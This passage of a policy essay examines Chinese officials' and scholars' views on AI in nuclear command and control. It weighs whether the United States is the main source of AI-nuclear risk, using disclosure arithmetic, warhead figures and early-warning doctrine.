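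Li writes about AI in a different tone. Chinese scholars worry that AI could cause accidental escalation, and they agree that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Li sees no major obstacle to an agreement with the United States on that point. Li therefore treats AI mainly as a source of accidents that both countries want to avoid, but missile defence as an American policy that threatens China. These views are consistent, so a Chinese expert who writes mildly about AI may still be worried about American nuclear forces.

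### Audience or conviction?

CISS holds unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Such talks are called Track 2 when academics and researchers attend, and Track 1.5 when officials also attend in a private capacity (Pacific Forum, 2024). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, which took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. There have also been public events, including one in Washington on January 10, 2025 (Xu, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, China Daily, 2025).

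Much of the work is basic. Each side has published three reports on AI terms, and the 2024 Tsinghua glossary starts by defining "weapon". This is slow but sensible, since neither government has defined "human control" in detail. Brookings says the participants could explore new issues before their governments had fully developed positions.

Participants in nuclear talks who hope to be invited back have a reason to be polite. After an earlier round, Pacific Forum (2019) reported that the Chinese participants "questioned US policy rather than challenged or denounced it". Chinese writing for other readers can be much harsher. A study of Chinese assessments over a decade, summarized in War on the Rocks, found that many Chinese strategists regard American arms-control proposals as a trap to lock in US nuclear superiority.

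The contrast does not prove that anyone changed their message for Americans, because the two groups may be different people. Experts who believe in cooperation are probably more willing to join a dialogue, and organizers are probably more likely to choose them. If so, their belief in cooperation would explain both why they took part and the tone they used.

A better test is to compare what the same person tells different readers. Sun and Xiao make essentially the same arguments in the Chinese and English versions of their 2026 essays. In September the centre also posted a Chinese translation of an article by Xiao in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, so it has not reserved the cooperative message for foreigners. This is only modest evidence, because an author who knows that Americans read Chinese would be careful in both languages.

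In the 2025 journal article, written for Chinese academics, Qi accuses the United States of trying to strengthen a one-sided advantage and contain Chinese AI. The examples of military racing are American, while China appears mainly as a supporter of good governance. In the 2026 essay, Qi describes China as seeking an advantage too. The readership may have affected how harshly Qi wrote about Washington, but Qi treats nuclear AI as a matter for joint control in both texts.

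The 2018 report is stronger evidence of conviction, because Chen and Zhu wrote it in Chinese more than a year before the Brookings dialogue began. Zhu's later work suggests that tone also depends on the subject. In a 2021 report, Zhu explored how China and the United States could respond together to the dangers of military AI. In a report on international rules, Zhu and Su Shi (2023) accused the United States and Europe of using "soft rules" to build their own advantage. The 2021 and 2023 reports were both in Chinese and came from the same centre.

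These authors could have been supporting their own government's line as much as reassuring Washington. The centre says it takes on research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. Xiao and Sun published in May 2026, around Trump's visit to Beijing, when the Chinese government wanted to restart talks on AI. Just before the summit, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI safety a shared challenge, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter that follows the Chinese debate.

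The centre's private advice would be better evidence of what its experts believe than their published essays. If its reports to ministries also treat American and Chinese systems as comparable risks, the experts very likely mean what they publish. Records of the closed meetings would also help, as would essays written when Beijing had broken off talks and a friendly tone was risky.

Public advice that Beijing did not welcome would also be telling. Qi's remark that China wants to change the balance in its own favour comes closest, since it is hard to reconcile with the official account of China as purely defensive. But the five essays in the 2026 collection include no proposal for China to take a first step alone, such as publishing how its officers check the software that supports nuclear decisions.

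## Does the evidence show that the United States is the main AI-nuclear risk?

The public evidence does not show that the United States is the main source of nuclear risk from AI. It supports the narrower claim that American sensors and weapons threaten China's ability to retaliate and that AI could make this threat worse. Supporting the broader claim would require comparing the United States with China and Russia, and no known Chinese study does this.

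### Who blames the United States, and for what

Most Chinese criticism of American nuclear conduct is not about AI in nuclear command. The table's third column shows whether each text mentions the 2022 US commitment or the 2024 Lima statement, both of which promise that people will decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

| Who speaks | US fact cited | Human-decision promise mentioned? | United States named? | Remedy proposed |
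|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry spokespeople, 2024 and 2025 | Size of the arsenal, first-use policy, nuclear modernization | No | Yes | Deep US nuclear cuts |
| Position paper (2021), Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), reply to the UN (April 2025) | None | No | No | Prudence by major powers, human control, a larger role for the UN |
| Arms control white paper (November 2025) | Missile defence, shifting nuclear policy, large stockpile | No | Not on AI; often "a certain country" elsewhere | US and Russian cuts, no-first-use pledges, AI rules made through the UN |
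| Xu Lin and co-authors in the *PLA Daily* (2021) | None reported | None reported | No, only an unnamed adversary | None reported |
| Liu and Li (2024) | Strategy documents, AI programmes and spending | No | Yes | Talks, and a stronger Chinese AI industry |
| Ding and Jiang (2025) | Six examples, from a general's remark to a new bomber | Yes, but they expect it to fail | Yes | Better Chinese warning, human approval of critical steps, talks |
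| Li Bin | Missile defence, the search for submarines and mobile missiles | The principle only | Yes | A US–China agreement that humans decide |
| Sun Chenghao (2026) | None in particular | Yes, Lima | Yes, as a partner | A wider Lima commitment, a study of the risks at each step |
| Qi Haotian (2026) | New deployments that press China to match them | Yes, Lima | Yes, together with China | A channel for AI incidents, no first use |

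None of these speakers wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they disagree about the cause of the danger. Ding and Jiang attribute it to the American pursuit of hegemony, while Qi attributes it to the ambitions of both countries.

No known text from a Chinese ministry or the State Council, the most authoritative sources, mentions a US nuclear system that uses AI. Ding and Jiang discuss several systems that might use it, but they speak only for themselves.

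No known Chinese text explicitly calls the United States the main source of nuclear risk from AI. Readers have to infer that claim by combining statements from different people. A defence ministry spokesman called the United States the greatest threat to global security without mentioning AI, and scholars criticise American AI without ranking it against other countries' AI.

Foreign summaries can make this combined claim look official. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) attributes to Beijing the view that American military AI would undermine crisis stability and threaten China's ability to retaliate. The only Chinese source Yuan cites for this view is Ding and Jiang's article. Another footnote reads only "Chinese sources here", evidently a placeholder that was never filled in.

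### The argument as premises

Someone who wanted to defend the claim could put it this way:

1. The United States is putting AI into nuclear command.
2. Advice from machines will weaken the judgment of the people who decide.
3. US forces threaten China's ability to retaliate.
4. China's own policy is restrained.

So the United States is the main source of nuclear risk from AI.

Ding and Jiang argue for the first three premises, and the white paper is the best official statement of the fourth. But the conclusion would not follow even if all four were true, because the argument leaves out Russia, which has a comparable arsenal and has not promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The premise about machine advice also applies to every nuclear power, so it cannot show that any one of them is the main risk.

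### AI in US nuclear command so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes that there was no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. If this is right, the first premise is false.

However, Shanahan's statement goes too far. It is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's testimony to Congress that March, which Shanahan quotes with an ellipsis in the middle. Saalman quotes the missing words, which mention opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). Cotton thus expressed an intention to adopt AI, though "gap" implies that STRATCOM still had work to do.

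The US military plainly wants AI in its nuclear command system and has begun using it at the edges, with tools such as NORAD's Pathfinder. Nobody has substantiated Ding and Jiang's claim that AI has spread to every part of American nuclear operations. In May 2026, Yuan still reported some consensus among Chinese experts against that view, but this repeats the 2023 finding and may not reflect newer work.

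Shanahan worries more about the indirect integration that Cotton raised in Omaha, and calls it all but certain. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. Indirect integration could also happen in Beijing or Moscow, so it is a concern for all nuclear states.

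### Why the country that publishes more looks worse

Most of the evidence about AI in American nuclear forces comes from American sources, and in Saalman's February 2026 survey China was a distant second in official coverage. But how much a government publishes depends on both what it does and how willing it is to talk about it.

Suppose two states, A and B, each use the same ten AI tools in their nuclear forces. The tools include software that merges radar tracks, searches satellite images for missile launchers and predicts when parts will fail. A discloses eight of the ten and B discloses one. An outsider who counts announcements will conclude that A uses eight times as much AI as B, although they use the same tools. If B then secretly adopts ten more, it will have twice as many as A, but the count of announcements will still be eight to one.

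The number of tools a state announces depends on how many it uses and what share of them it makes public. Outsiders see only the announced number, so a low number can mean that a state has few tools or that it keeps them secret. Counting announcements therefore cannot settle the question, though this is no reason to think that China has as many tools as the United States.

Counting public statements is also flawed because promises of restraint add to the total, so a government that proposed no limits would have fewer statements to count. Saalman's American material includes the 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop. It also includes bills introduced in both houses of Congress in 2023 to deny funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control.

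Technical, media and industry reports cover the three countries more evenly, and Saalman uses them to compare particular weapons. These comparisons also need care, because the survey's summary lists the DF-26 missile among systems that China has given AI-related functions, while the relevant chapter says only that AI would improve the missile's precision. The survey finds no explicit mention of AI in the American Trident submarine missile, and says that the guidance system of the American land-based Minuteman does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

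The United States also publishes a great deal about its nuclear command structure and its promises but little about the software it runs. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, call both countries opaque about AI's role in nuclear command, which is compatible with Saalman's ranking because of this gap in what the United States publishes. Lin goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, saying the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. Pathfinder is at least a partial exception.

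Disclosure can still cause harm. Shanahan argues that the perception alone that a state is adding AI to nuclear command could be destabilizing, so Cotton's speeches may have alarmed Chinese planners regardless of what STRATCOM later installed. But secrecy can also be destabilizing, since an American planner who knows nothing about China's software may assume the worst.

### Machine advice and human judgment

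Lin imagines an extreme case of the dependence on machines that worries Ding and Jiang, in which software handles everything from the first satellite reading to a confident recommendation. The leader would still decide, but the software would be the leader's only source of information.

Such a chain would lose the human check that exposed the false alarm of 1979, when a training tape made US computers show a Soviet attack. A realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce, so someone had to look beyond the sensor readings to recognize the mistake. Lin argues that an AI told to combine all those readings would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real.

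Language models may bring a further problem. Saalman summarizes research in which they tended to escalate simulated crises, partly because their training texts contain more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. She raises this while discussing Chinese military researchers who connected an experimental system to commercial chatbots from Baidu and iFlytek. The main study she cites is from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

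It is reasonable to claim that machine advice can weaken human judgment, but too strong to claim that it always will. Lin considers an application safer if mistakes do little harm, if people have time to review the output, and if they can check it against a clear right answer. Software that predicts when a missile part will fail does well on all three criteria, while software that recommends a response during an attack does badly. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control in some areas, for example by helping to screen people who have access to nuclear weapons.

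These tests are a fair basis for criticising some of the decision support that STRATCOM wants, and they apply equally to Chinese software.

### The threat to China's ability to retaliate

The premise about retaliation is the strongest because it is specific to the United States and well supported. Shanahan and Lin both warn that AI could destabilize relations between nuclear powers by helping one find the other's best-hidden missiles. Saalman describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could also expose US missile submarines. The report suggested exploring land-based missiles on mobile launchers as further protection.

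Even a small improvement in tracking could worry Beijing, because it could greatly reduce the number of Chinese warheads that survive an American first strike. Suppose China has 600 warheads and a first strike would destroy 90 percent of them, leaving 60. If better tracking raised the success rate to 95 percent, only 30 would survive, and American missile defences would have half as many to stop. If China had 1,000 warheads, the more effective strike would leave 50, so a larger arsenal would make up for most of the loss. These success rates are invented, and neither government publishes its own estimates.

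The same arithmetic helps explain why China might build more weapons in response to better American sensors. It does not prove that China is building them for that reason, since a government might also want a larger arsenal for prestige or for leverage in a war over Taiwan.

This premise would still be true if STRATCOM banned AI from nuclear command, so it supports a narrower conclusion than its defenders need.

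### How restrained is China?

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, to keep the decision to use them under human control, and not to take part in an AI arms race. In October 2025 its UN delegation called for restraint in developing AI weapons, in a statement Yuan quotes. But China has avoided more specific commitments with other countries, such as the 2024 Seoul text on military AI. In February 2026 both China and the United States stayed out of another joint declaration on military AI, according to a Reuters report Yuan cites. China's record at such meetings was therefore no longer clearly weaker than the US record.

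Evidence about China's arsenal is much better than evidence about its nuclear software, because software is much harder to inspect than missiles.

The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), released in December 2025, is the most detailed recent American account of China's forces. It estimates that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024, a slower rate of growth than in earlier years, and that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2020 the department put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double in a decade. The stockpile has roughly tripled since then, though the 2020 figure may have been too low.

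A larger Chinese threat helps the Pentagon justify American spending, which could lead it to overstate the threat. In this edition of its report, however, it reported the slowdown in warhead production, which weakens the case for alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also noted that the report departed from the language of recent editions and highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilize relations. A political interest in better relations could lead the Pentagon to understate a threat.

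Only some of the department's claims have independent support. It says that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos at three large fields. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) says that the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, although the Pentagon may have other intelligence. The federation and other groups revealed the fields themselves in 2021, so their existence is not in doubt. They have room for up to 320 launchers.

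### Faster Chinese warning

The most important charge for AI risk is that China is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which the Department of Defense describes as similar to launch on warning. The department says Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars could then confirm the report. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the department sees as practice for such a response.

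The department qualifies nearly every part of this account with "probably" or "reportedly". The account is stronger on equipment than on intentions, because a country can want early warning without deciding to launch on it. Korda adds that China's combination of satellites and radars appears to resemble the American and Russian practice of double-checking warnings, which should reduce false alarms.

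The new silos nevertheless make launch on warning more tempting. An attacker can find them in commercial satellite images without AI, so China may have to launch the missiles before they are hit. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would face less danger from false warnings, because it would have no such missiles to launch early. By building silos, China has made its own warning software more important. The United States accepted a similar risk with its Minuteman missiles decades ago.

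A state with a no-first-use policy could still launch after a false alarm. China does not say in its public documents whether AI helps to judge warnings, so these documents do not show whether its system is safer or more dangerous than the American one.

China's doubts about its own forces could also push it towards automation. The Department of Defense says the dismissal of Rocket Force commanders and a top missile engineer for corruption may have made leaders question the force's readiness. If so, and if Horowitz is right that such insecurity encourages risky uses of AI, part of the pressure on Beijing comes from its own military and would persist even if the United States stopped improving its sensors.

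### China's military AI and other American charges

China is also developing the kind of surveillance that Ding and Jiang fear from the United States. The Department of Defense counts more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of intelligence and reconnaissance, and says China is investing in automatic detection and tracking from low orbit. Saalman cites reports that an AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in 2022. A carrier is much easier to find than a missile submarine, but Yuan cites a *Foreign Affairs* article that says China eventually hopes to track American submarines around the world.

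Yuan says the Chinese military also wants AI for decision support and target selection. It has shown no public sign of putting such software in charge of nuclear weapons, though Yuan says information about AI in China's nuclear forces is hard to find. Chinese specialists seem cautious in principle. Yuan reports that they still have fairly little trust in AI for nuclear command and stress the need for human intervention.

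Some American charges concern policy more than technology. The Department of Defense says that China probably wants nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons for limited retaliation against military targets, and increasingly uses its nuclear forces to deter other countries from intervening with conventional forces. It also says that China has refused serious talks on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, citing no first use and American policy on Taiwan. The department acknowledges that China made one exception when it affirmed human control over nuclear use.

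These charges weaken the premise that China is restrained, but they do not refute it. China still has a much smaller arsenal than the United States, and Korda calculates that even 1,000 warheads would leave it several thousand short of either the United States or Russia. A state can have a restrained policy on nuclear use while building forces that make accidents more likely, and China's declared policy is more restrained than its recent construction.

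### The same tool in American and Chinese hands

Chinese officials and scholars have made each of the points in the following reply, although no known Chinese text combines them. The United States has far more warheads than China, keeps land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, and refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first. The same AI tool could therefore be more dangerous if the United States used it than if China did.

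Lin's general approach supports this reasoning. Lin argues that judging the risks of AI in nuclear command requires looking at a country's forces, doctrine and command arrangements. It would therefore be a mistake to treat American and Chinese programs as equally dangerous just because they do the same thing.

The argument that the United States is the main risk is convincing for software that finds targets. Mennesson and Harjani give estimates of about 3,700 American warheads and 600 Chinese ones. If AI located most of China's mobile launchers, the United States would have enough weapons to attack them, and its policy would allow it to strike first. China could not disarm the United States with the same software, because it has too few warheads and many American ones are on submarines at sea.

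Warning software is a harder case. An American error could release a much larger attack than a Chinese one, and the United States keeps open the option of launching on warning. But an American president could wait out an uncertain alarm, knowing that submarines would survive to retaliate. Chinese leaders have a smaller, more vulnerable force and might feel more pressure to launch early, so a false alarm could be more likely to start a war from their side. China's submarines and mobile missiles reduce that pressure as long as they stay hidden. Better American tracking of these forces would increase it, making the United States partly responsible for the danger of a Chinese mistake.

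The reply gives good reason to worry more about American targeting software than about the Chinese equivalent. It does not show that the United States is the main risk overall, because most of it also applies to Russia. Mennesson and Harjani give an estimate of 4,309 Russian warheads, more than the American total, and Russia, like the United States, has not pledged to refrain from using nuclear weapons first.
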